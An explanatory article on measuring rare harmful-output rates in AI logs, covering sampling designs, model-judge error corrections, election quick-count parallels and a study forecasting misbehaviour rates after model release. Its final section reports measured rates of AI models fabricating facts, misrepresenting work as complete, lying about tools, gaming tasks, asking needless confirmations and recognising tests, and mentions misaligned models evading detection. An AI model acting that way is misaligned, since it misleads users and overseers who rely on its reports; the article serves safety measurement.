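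Clustering can also make it unclear whether a rate refers to prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a safety test in which a developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. The developer reported problems with 4 prompts, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses, but the developer didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. That rate was 0.24% if each of the four prompts had one bad response, and 1.22% if all five were bad each time.

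The simplest correction is to divide the sample size by the design effect before calculating the interval, but this is only approximate. In the coverage tests of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which used questions that came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell-shaped approximation.)

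A developer can often avoid the problem by drawing individual outputs at random from the whole log, an option election observers don't have. In a simple random sample of outputs, every set of 10,000 is equally likely, however the harmful ones are grouped. Grouping outputs into conversations therefore doesn't change how much the number of harmful outputs varies between samples, and the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval keeps its coverage of the log's rate. The drawback is that a judge may need to read a whole conversation to label one output, when labelling the other outputs in it would take little extra work.

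Clustering matters again when the developer applies the estimate to another month. If a few users caused most of October's harmful outputs, November's rate depends on whether similar users appear, and even a full review of October's log provides little evidence about that.

### Sampling risky outputs more often

Precision depends on how many harmful outputs the judge sees. Most large platforms already have a classifier that gives each item a risk score. The developer can sample high-scoring outputs more often, so the judge is likely to see more harmful ones, and then give each high-scoring output less weight in the estimate. The score affects only the chance of selection, and the judge still decides what is harmful.

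Two standard estimators apply this weighting. Let N be the number of outputs in the log and n the number of draws, and let yᵢ equal 1 if sampled output i is harmful and 0 otherwise.

- Horvitz–Thompson, for samples without repeats: (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, where πᵢ is the probability that output i is in the sample.
- Hansen–Hurwitz, for draws that put each output back: (1/(nN)) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of choosing output i on a single draw.

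An output with a one-in-four chance of being sampled thus counts as four. Both estimators are correct on average, even if the classifier is poor, as long as every harmful output has some known chance of being sampled.

Suppose a classifier marks 20,000 of the 1,000,000 outputs as high-risk, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The other 980,000 contain 200. The developer can afford 10,000 labels and can divide them in several ways:

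| Labels: high-risk / low-risk | Harmful outputs found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 10 | 314 |
| 2,222 / 7,778 | 90 | 176 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 201 | 203 |
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 360 | 444 |

The best of these splits reduces the standard error by 44%. Shifting more of the sample to high-risk outputs finds more harmful ones but makes the estimate less precise, and a 9,000/1,000 split is less precise than a simple random sample. With that split, each sampled low-risk output represents 980 outputs, so each one found to be harmful adds 980 to the estimate.

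YouTube described a system of this kind in 2019. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu wrote that uniform samples of videos often contained no violations of the rarer policies. He derived a sampling rule in which a video's chance of selection is proportional to its weight in the quantity being estimated, such as its share of views, times the square root of the violation rate among videos with the same score. The best split in the table follows this rule. The high-risk outputs are harmful 196 times as often as the low-risk ones, so each should be 14 times as likely to be chosen. At YouTube, the method more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and shortened the interval by over 30%.

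Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, now does this every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy. A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one. The system gives each post a sampling weight of

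w = Cᵛ(sᵞ + ε)

where C is its number of views, s is its risk score, and ε is a small constant that keeps every post's chance above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. A post without a score gets that day's median. A language model then labels the sampled posts, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy area, and a version of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator turns the labels into a rate.

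With the same number of labels, Pinterest's samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating posts in three policy areas as samples weighted by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much this narrowed its intervals.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating, and drew 500 samples of 10,000 for each value of γ. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the range of the estimates by about 46%. With γ = 4, violating posts made up 20% of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1. A few posts had such large weights that the 10,000 draws gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones.

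The simulations also support the claim that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When the researchers made the risk scores much less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the range grew by 63%.

### How one missed item can ruin an interval

An estimate can be correct on average and still have an interval that often misses the true total. In the example with 5,000 labels in each group, the low-risk sample contains on average about one harmful output, which counts as 196 in the estimate. In 36% of samples it contains none, and the estimate is about 800 instead of 1,000. The low-risk labels are then all the same, so the usual variance formula adds nothing for the uncertainty about that group. The interval runs from roughly 710 to 890 and misses the true total. Coverage is about 64%, nearly as bad as for the Wald interval with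 1,000 labels, although the developer has labelled 10,000 outputs and found about 200 harmful ones.

A bootstrap wouldn't reveal the problem, because it redraws only from the labelled outputs, and none of the labelled low-risk outputs is harmful. Pinterest uses a bootstrap and flags days when a few heavily weighted posts dominate the estimate. This catches a large-weight violation only if it is in the sample. The zero-count bound allows for harmful outputs that the sample missed. Finding none among 5,000 sampled low-risk outputs is compatible with a rate of up to 3.7/5,000, or about 720 harmful outputs in the whole low-risk group.

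Liu found the same fault in a simulated example. When a sample of 1,000 labels contained no violation from the low-risk group, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. He then tested the coverage of several interval formulas on 4,000 simulated samples from data resembling YouTube's. Intervals based on the normal approximation had poor coverage until the sample size reached about 100,000. Jeffreys intervals, calculated separately for each risk group and then combined, also had poor coverage in small samples, because they were too high. Adding half a harmful output to a group, as the Jeffreys method in effect does, has little effect in a simple random sample, but in the example's low-risk group it would add 98 to the estimated total. A stratified version of the Wilson interval worked best, with coverage slightly above 95%.

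In Pinterest's published simulations, Dobi and colleagues measured how widely the 500 estimates varied, which shows how long a correct interval should be. They did not report how often an interval calculated from a single sample contained the true rate, and neither did the review of the State of Mexico quick count. Pinterest's daily interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals of this kind performed poorly in Liu's tests, although Pinterest's larger samples should help.

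Liu's other remedy limits the weights. The developer draws a fraction λ of the sample without regard to risk scores and the rest according to risk, so no item can weigh more than 1/λ times what it would in an ordinary random sample. He suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.3, the bad 9,000/1,000 split becomes 6,360/3,640. Each low-risk output then represents about 270 outputs instead of 980, and the standard error falls from 444 to about 235. The mixture also keeps sampling score groups that had no violations in the past. A rule based only on past data would never sample those groups again, so people who want to evade the classifier could post there without being checked.

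Some of YouTube's human verdicts arrived after the estimate was due, like results from late polling stations. If reviewers check the riskiest videos first, the missing verdicts are mostly for low-risk videos. Calculating the violation rate separately for each score group corrects for this. As with polling stations, it can't correct for delays that depend on the result itself, such as when violations take longer to confirm. Liu therefore recommended waiting until few verdicts were missing.

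### The chance of harm on a single prompt

A harmful-output rate describes a whole log, but some researchers estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to one particular prompt. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse the same prompt a thousand times and then give a harmful answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

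The expected rate of harmful output across a log is the average probability that a prompt produces harm, with each prompt weighted by how often users send it. Very different systems can have the same rate. A log with 1,000 harmful outputs in 1,000,000 could come from 1,000 prompts that almost always produce harm, or from a million prompts that each do so one time in a thousand. In the first case the developer could remove nearly all the harm by blocking a few kinds of request, but in the second it would have to change the model.

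When a prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer, ordinary sampling gives a lower limit of zero for that probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. A program searches for continuations that a judge labels harmful, multiplies the probabilities along each one, and adds up the results. The search finds only some of the harmful answers, so the sum can't exceed the true probability. This lower limit has no sampling error and needs no confidence level, though it still depends on the judge.

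In one test, a small Llama model was given a request about bomb ingredients, and each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Ordinary sampling gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0% to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful answer, while the search gave a lower limit of about 1 in 2.4 million. The lower limit proves that the model can produce a harmful answer, but the true probability could be anywhere between that limit and several per cent.

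Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to many prompts for future work. This is a large step because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A full review of a log can't check a limit for one prompt, since the log may contain that exact prompt only once. The developer would have to run it again many times. If the true probability were 1 in 2.4 million, the developer would need about seven million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

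## When the full review is itself wrong

A coverage test assumes that the full count is right. Mexico's district officials can recount the ballots if they doubt a figure, but an AI developer has no equivalent of a ballot to check, because whether an output is harmful depends on a written definition, and two careful readers can apply it to the same output and disagree.

People also can't read the whole log, so the judge in an exhaustive review has to be a model. At Pinterest, according to Dobi and colleagues, a language model labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers do. At the reviewers' pace, a log of 1,000,000 outputs would take more than three months to read.

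Human reviewers and language models both make mistakes. Dobi and colleagues scored them against labels from Pinterest's policy experts. In one policy area, a single trained reviewer wrongly flagged a share of harmless items 1.9 percentage points higher than a majority vote of three reviewers did, so the single reviewer's error rate on those items was at least 1.9%. Ordinary content is probably easier to judge than the items in a test set. Across two policy areas, the share of violating items that individual language models found ranged from 14.0 points below a single reviewer's share to 8.2 points above it.

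### How a few wrong flags distort a rare count

Suppose a model judge reviews the same log of 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The judge's count is 1,899, or 0.19% of the log, which is almost twice the true rate. More than half of its flags are wrong. In general, the judge's rate is

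p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

where θ is the true harmful-output rate, r is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags (its recall), and f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags (its false-positive rate). When harm is rare, almost the whole log is harmless, so even a tiny f produces many wrong flags. Poor recall does less damage, because the judge can't miss more harmful outputs than there are.

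Suppose people carefully label a random sample of 10,000 outputs and find 10 harmful ones. Their interval, about 0.05% to 0.18%, contains the true rate of 0.1% but misses the judge's "full count" of 0.19%, so a coverage test would record a failure. Over many such samples, the Clopper–Pearson interval would contain the true rate 98% of the time and the judge's figure only 42% of the time. A sample of 40,000 would look even worse, because its interval would contain the judge's figure less than 1% of the time.

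The same judge's total would be almost exactly right if 1% of the outputs were harmful, because its two kinds of error would nearly cancel out. It would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful outputs and 990 harmless ones, for a total of 9,990. If only 0.01% were harmful, it would flag about 1,090 outputs, eleven times the true number. The judge's count would also understate progress. If the developer halved the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the count would fall by only 24%.

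Statistics on agreement between the judge and people can hide all this. In the example, the judge labels 99.89% of outputs correctly. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is 0.62, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using such a figure to justify tests on a judge's raw scores. In his simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a spurious finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". With yes-or-no labels, high agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

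### When one judge labels both the sample and the log

The opposite problem arises if the developer also uses the model judge for the sample. The judge then flags an average of 19 outputs in a sample of 10,000, and a count of 19 gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.11% to 0.30%. That interval includes the judge's figure of 0.19% but misses the true rate of 0.1%. Over many samples, the interval would include the judge's figure at least 95% of the time, but the true rate only about 38% of the time.

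Comparing a sample estimate with a full review by the same judge tests the random draw, the handling of missing outputs and the interval formula. It can't test the judge, whose errors affect the estimate and the review equally. The redraws of the State of Mexico election didn't reveal the errors in the telephoned figures for a similar reason.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards from the judge's rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

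θ̂ = (p̂ − f̂) / (r̂ − f̂)

The hats mark estimates. In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives exactly 0.1%.

To estimate r and f, the developer has people label a calibration set, a smaller group of outputs that the judge has also labelled. The formula assumes that the judge has the same r and f on the calibration set as on the log. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two need not contain the same share of harmful outputs. A developer can therefore add known harmful outputs to the calibration set to measure recall, provided they are as easy to recognise as those in the log.

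At low rates the weak point is f. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless outputs and the developer already knows that r is 90%. On average the judge will have wrongly flagged one of them, but the actual number varies:

- With no wrong flags (37% of the time), f̂ is zero and the corrected rate is 0.21%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.19%.
- With one wrong flag (also 37%), the corrected rate is 0.1%, which is right.
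- With two or more (26%), the corrected rate is negative.

The variance formula shows why this happens:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(p̂) + θ² Var(r̂) + (1 − θ)² Var(f̂)] / (r − f)²

In a full review, the first term is zero because the judge has labelled every output. When θ is 0.001, uncertainty about recall has little effect because the formula multiplies it by θ². But the factor in front of Var(f̂) is almost 1, so nearly all of any error in f̂ carries over to the estimate. In the example, the best calibration set would contain roughly 100 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

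Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for the uncertainty in all three inputs. They first add a small number of imaginary right and wrong labels to each count so that no variance is zero. In simulations of a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, their interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. At most accuracies, intervals from the raw judge labels almost never contained the true value. On real comparisons between chatbots, with human votes as the truth, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

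Those tests involved common events, and the intervals for the chatbots were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For the rare-harm example, suppose people label 10,000 random outputs and the judge makes its typical errors on them, flagging 9 of the 10 harmful outputs and 10 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The method then gives an interval of 0.022% to 0.187%. The Clopper–Pearson interval from the same human labels alone is slightly narrower, at 0.048% to 0.184%, even though the method also uses a million model labels.

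Lee and colleagues also found that, in their chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate a lower variance than human labels alone, although a judge did pass on an easier benchmark. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reach a similar condition for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. They also measure how much certifying power a developer loses by having to estimate r and f. They warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures. Their simulations used 100 human labels and a limit of 25%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 100 random outputs would usually include no harmful ones, so recall could not be estimated.

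*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the Rogan–Gladen formula and computes its intervals with a bootstrap that also redraws the human-labelled set. This works when the judge makes plenty of errors in that set. If people found no wrong flags, none of the redrawn sets will contain any either, and the interval will not include the uncertainty about f.

### Reusing an old calibration set

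Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge once and apply the same r and f every month. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two models that answered the same exam questions. The paper summarises a judge by J = r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09 for the second's. In one comparison, using a single calibration set for both models led to a confident but wrong estimate that the better model was worse.

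Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a correction, but a high J isn't enough when harm is rare. The judge in the example has a high J of 0.899, yet 1,000 checked harmless outputs are far too few to correct its count. A small drift in f would also barely change J. If a new version of the chatbot wrote in a style that raised f from 0.1% to 0.15%, and the developer kept using the old value, the corrected rate would be 0.156% instead of the true 0.1%.

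A calibration set can also be unrepresentative from the start. If it contains mostly borderline outputs, f̂ will be too high for ordinary traffic and the correction will subtract too much. Pinterest avoids this by drawing its validation items with the same probabilities as its daily sample and weighting them the same way. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula when f̂ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, f is more than half of the measured rate, so by that rule Pinterest would apply the correction, which would need tens of thousands of human labels to be useful.

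### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's rate and subtracts the judge's average error, without estimating r and f separately:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

m is the number of outputs people have labelled, Yⱼ is 1 if people call output j harmful and 0 otherwise, and Ŷⱼ is the judge's label for the same output. If people labelled 10,000 outputs, the judge would typically flag 10 of them wrongly and miss 1 harmful one. Its average error is then (10 − 1)/10,000, or 0.09%, and the corrected rate is 0.19% − 0.09% = 0.1%.

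The estimate is correct on average, whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the log. If they aren't, the estimate can be far off. Suppose half of the calibration set is harmful because the developer wanted enough examples to measure recall. The judge misses 10% of that half, so it appears to under-flag much more than it does on the full log, and the "corrected" rate comes out at 5.1%, about fifty times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give the correct 0.1%.

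A small human-labelled sample can also fail to correct the judge's errors. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains, on average, about one disagreement between the human labels and the judge. A third of such samples contain none, in which case the estimate stays at 0.19% and the usual variance formula gives the correction zero uncertainty. If the review was exhaustive, the interval then has zero width around the wrong number.

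A refined version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂ₘ)

Ȳ is the harm rate people found in the labelled sample, and p̂ₘ is the judge's rate on the same sample. If the judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the whole log, the sample probably underrepresents harm, so the formula raises the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value in the example is 0.47, almost exactly the share of the judge's flags that are right.

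Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the original method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. Their variance formulas give the following standard errors for the number of harmful outputs in the log when people label a random 10,000 outputs and the judge labels all 1,000,000.

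| | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% | Judge wrongly flags 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 314 | 314 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 365 | 152 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 330 | 141 |
| PPI++ | 238 | 137 |

With the first judge, only PPI++ improves on the human labels, but with the second, all three methods cut the standard error by more than half. A developer would therefore gain more by making the judge flag fewer harmless outputs than by choosing a better formula.

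PPI++ estimates λ from the same human labels, which is unreliable when they include few harmful outputs. If they include none, the estimates of λ and the harm rate are both zero. Arawjo adjusts the method for small samples, and his software does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. For rare harm, a sensible minimum would depend on how many harmful outputs people have found.

### When observers doubt the official count

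Election observers often trust the full count less than their own sample. Their quick counts, or parallel vote tabulations, use the figures that officials announce at each sampled station. So if someone changes the figures later, the official total can move outside the sample's interval.

This happened in Zambia's presidential election of 13 August 2026. The Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a non-partisan coalition, sent observers to a random sample of 1,500 of the country's 13,529 polling stations and received results from 1,491. CCMG (2026) published its estimates from this sample beside the official results.

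| | Interval from the sample | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Hakainde Hichilema | 54.3–57.7% | 60.5% |
| Brian Mundubile | 40.7–44.0% | 37.9% |
| Turnout | 52.9–54.1% | 57.23% |
| Rejected ballots | 2.6–2.9% | 2.5% |

CCMG concluded that Hichilema, the incumbent, had won with more than half the vote, but that someone had added votes for his party in 30 of the 226 constituencies.

Chance can't reasonably explain the gap. CCMG doesn't state a confidence level, but if it is the usual 95%, official turnout is about twelve standard errors above the estimate. The nine missing stations can't explain it either. Even if everyone there had voted for Hichilema, his estimated share would have risen by only about 0.3 points. DW reported that the electoral commission declared the winner with five constituencies still untallied. If those five were of average size and had given Hichilema no votes, his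 official share would still have been about 59%, above the top of the interval.

Added votes, however, are consistent with all four rows of the table. The gap in turnout is about 330,000 ballots. If all of them were extra votes for Hichilema, his share would rise from 56.0% to 58.9%, and the remaining difference from the official result would be within the margin of error. The extra ballots would also lower the share of rejected ballots from 2.8% to 2.6%.

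CCMG could check 24 of the sampled stations directly, because observers had obtained the tally-centre records for four constituencies. At 13, the tally centre's figures matched those announced at the station. At ten, the tally centre had more votes for Hichilema's party, by an average of 178, while the other candidates' votes were unchanged. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the party, all ten would help it only about once in 1,000 times.

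The station records also show additions outside the 30 constituencies on CCMG's list. In Kalomo Central, which isn't on the list, the party gained 163 and 170 votes at two of the five sampled stations. In Mongu Central, by contrast, all nine sampled stations matched the tally centre's records, but official turnout was 90%, compared with CCMG's estimate of 51% to 61%. Any votes added there must have been added at stations outside the sample.

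This evidence strongly favours the sample over the official count. Africa Confidential's *HH's poll overkill threatens legitimacy* (2026) likewise described an emerging consensus that the ruling party had stuffed ballots. But a parallel count's accuracy depends on how its stations are selected. Mundubile claimed victory based on his own party's tally, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Opposition Leader Claims Election Victory Amid Reports of Violence* (2026). CCMG's random sample put him almost 14 points behind.

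CCMG's decision rule is too simple, though. After Zambia's 2016 election, CCMG (2016) said that official results within its margin of error "truly reflect the ballots cast". But such a result shows only that any manipulation was too small for the sample to detect. In 2026, someone could have moved Hichilema's share by one percentage point without taking it outside the margin of error.

Matching totals can also hide local problems. Moving votes from one party to another, for example, does not change turnout. In the 2024 election for governor of Edo State in Nigeria, official turnout was 22.4%, well inside the interval of 20.9% to 24.1% in Yiaga Africa's *Post Election Statement on the September 2024 Edo State Governorship Election* (2024). Yet the observers said the results were inconsistent with their sample. TheCable lists four party results, from three of the state's 18 local government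 areas, that fell outside the estimates.

Four misses would not be unusual in themselves. Three parties in 18 areas give 54 intervals, and at 95% confidence two or three of those should miss by chance. The stronger evidence is that three of the four misses were in Oredo and Egor, two of the four areas where Yiaga Africa had reported disruption while officials were adding up the results.

### Finding out which side erred

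A developer whose careful sample disagrees with the exhaustive review can begin as CCMG did, by comparing the two sets of labels for the same outputs. The gap between the two rates has two parts:

full review − sample estimate = (p̂ − p̂ₘ) + (p̂ₘ − Ȳ)

The first part is the difference between the judge's flag rates in the whole log and in the sample. It measures how unrepresentative the sample was by the judge's standard. The second part is the disagreement between the judge and the people who labelled the sample. In the example, the judge flags about 19 of the 10,000 sampled outputs, the same rate as in the whole log, so the first part is close to zero and the second accounts for nearly all of the gap.

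If the judge had instead flagged only 10 of the sampled outputs and people had agreed with every flag, the labels would not explain the gap. Either the sample was unlucky (which would happen about 2% of the time), the sampling frame was incomplete, or the judge's prompt or version was different when it labelled the rest of the log. Mongu Central's records had this pattern, since every sampled unit agreed but there was a large gap in the total.

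To find out who is right when labels disagree, the developer needs a panel of experts to label a fresh random subset without knowing how anyone else has labelled it. Relabelling with the same model would catch only its random errors, because the model would probably repeat any systematic ones.

The subset must include outputs that the judge did not flag. An audit of flagged outputs alone can reveal wrong flags but not missed harm, so it can only lower the count. In the example, it would give a total of 900 and miss the other 100 harmful outputs. If the judge caught only half of the harmful outputs, the audit would miss 500.

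Suppose the panel relabels 500 of the 1,899 flagged outputs and 8,000 of the 998,101 unflagged ones. It should find about 237 harmful outputs among the 500, which puts the number of correct flags at roughly 900, give or take 70. The judge's total could still be right if it had missed as many harmful outputs as it wrongly flagged. But there would then be about 1,000 harmful outputs among the unflagged ones, and the panel's 8,000 should contain about eight. With only 100 missed in the whole log, the panel would find two or fewer about 95% of the time. The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

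| Flagged outputs that the panel confirms | Harmful outputs among the unflagged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About half | Two or fewer | The full review counted too many |
| Nearly all | None | The full review is about right, and the original sample or its labels are wrong |
| Nearly all | Several | The full review counted too few |

The panel's mistakes matter most among the unflagged outputs, where one wrong "harmful" label would add about 125 to the estimated total. In *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, Leipus (2026) found in simulations that concentrating reviews on high-risk items can introduce bias when the classifier's errors are large relative to the true rate. Having a second and third expert confirm every harmful label among the unflagged outputs would take little extra work, because there should be few such labels.

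Sometimes the sample and the full review disagree because the policy is unclear, and neither is mistaken. Pinterest's experts found that the content its model wrongly flagged was mostly borderline under the policy and rarely plainly harmless. When frequently viewed items keep appearing in its samples, Pinterest separates labelling errors from cases where the policy is unclear. If unclear cases account for much of the gap between the estimate and the full count, the developer has to settle the definition and relabel both the sample and the log before it can test the interval.

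Even a good panel can miss harm that nobody knows how to recognise. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. The sample, the full review and the panel might then all give the same underestimate of the harm rate.

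## How AI estimates have fared against later measurement

OpenAI has run the closest published counterpart to a quick count with a later check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then measured how often they did after release. Such a forecast can be wrong because traffic changes or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in real use.

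### Replaying real conversations

The method has four steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Have a model judge label each response for each category of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same judge with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model.

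The study uses about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4. All come from users who let OpenAI use their data, and the sample leaves out business accounts, chats with file attachments and traffic from other companies' software. The study has forecasts for 20 categories in each of three releases, which gives 60 pairs of forecast and outcome.

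A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Real conversation openings reduce this risk because they rarely look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the tasks in each group of standard evaluations.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, although the model was already in use.

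### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table gives rates per 100,000 responses. The last column shows whether the outcome falls inside a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval around the forecast. The intervals assume 200,000 replayed responses, which is about the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study and is consistent with the smallest forecasts.

| | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Inside interval? |
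|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disallowed content** | | | | |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | No |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | No |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Yes |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | Yes |
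| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | Yes |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | No |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | Yes |
| **Misaligned conduct** | | | | |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Yes |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | No |
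| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Yes |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | No |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Yes |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Yes |

("Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.)

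Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the outcome. The other five were all too low. The worst was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the forecast rate.

Across all 60 pairs, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are about 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For the 20 categories in the table, the correlation was 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the GPT-5.2 rates used unchanged as forecasts.

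### The contest with "no change"

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same. They scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the outcome:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Each rate is calculated as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where N is the number of real responses in the sample and K is the number that the judge flagged. The added ½ prevents forecasts of exactly zero.

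The simulation scored better than a forecast of "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The result depended on three categories that were common or badly predicted, since the other 17 together made little difference. The simulation gained a lot by predicting that lying about tools would triple, but it lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts and also lost heavily on calculator hacking.

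This score gives more weight to accuracy in common categories. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the forecast for fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, but the second error counted about 40 times as much in the score. A developer that worries most about rare, severe harm would need to use a different score or weight the categories by severity.

A clerical error nearly changed the result. Someone had entered the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" prediction look much worse than it was. With the wrong figure, the simulation did better on average, though not significantly. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes and reported the results with both figures.

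The simulation did better against OpenAI's older method, which tests models on difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. The team converted those test results into expected rates using the relationship between test results and real rates for three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories where both methods gave a forecast (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the older method's estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they made before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

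For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 changes in disallowed content that both methods predicted, the simulation got the direction right in 20 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 16.

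### Where the errors came from

The intervals in the table contain 11 of the 20 outcomes, so coverage is 55% instead of 95%. If the intervals were independent and sampling were the only source of error, the chance of nine or more misses would be about one in five million. The count stays at 11 after also allowing for sampling error in the measured outcomes. As with missing polling stations, a larger sample would have made coverage worse.

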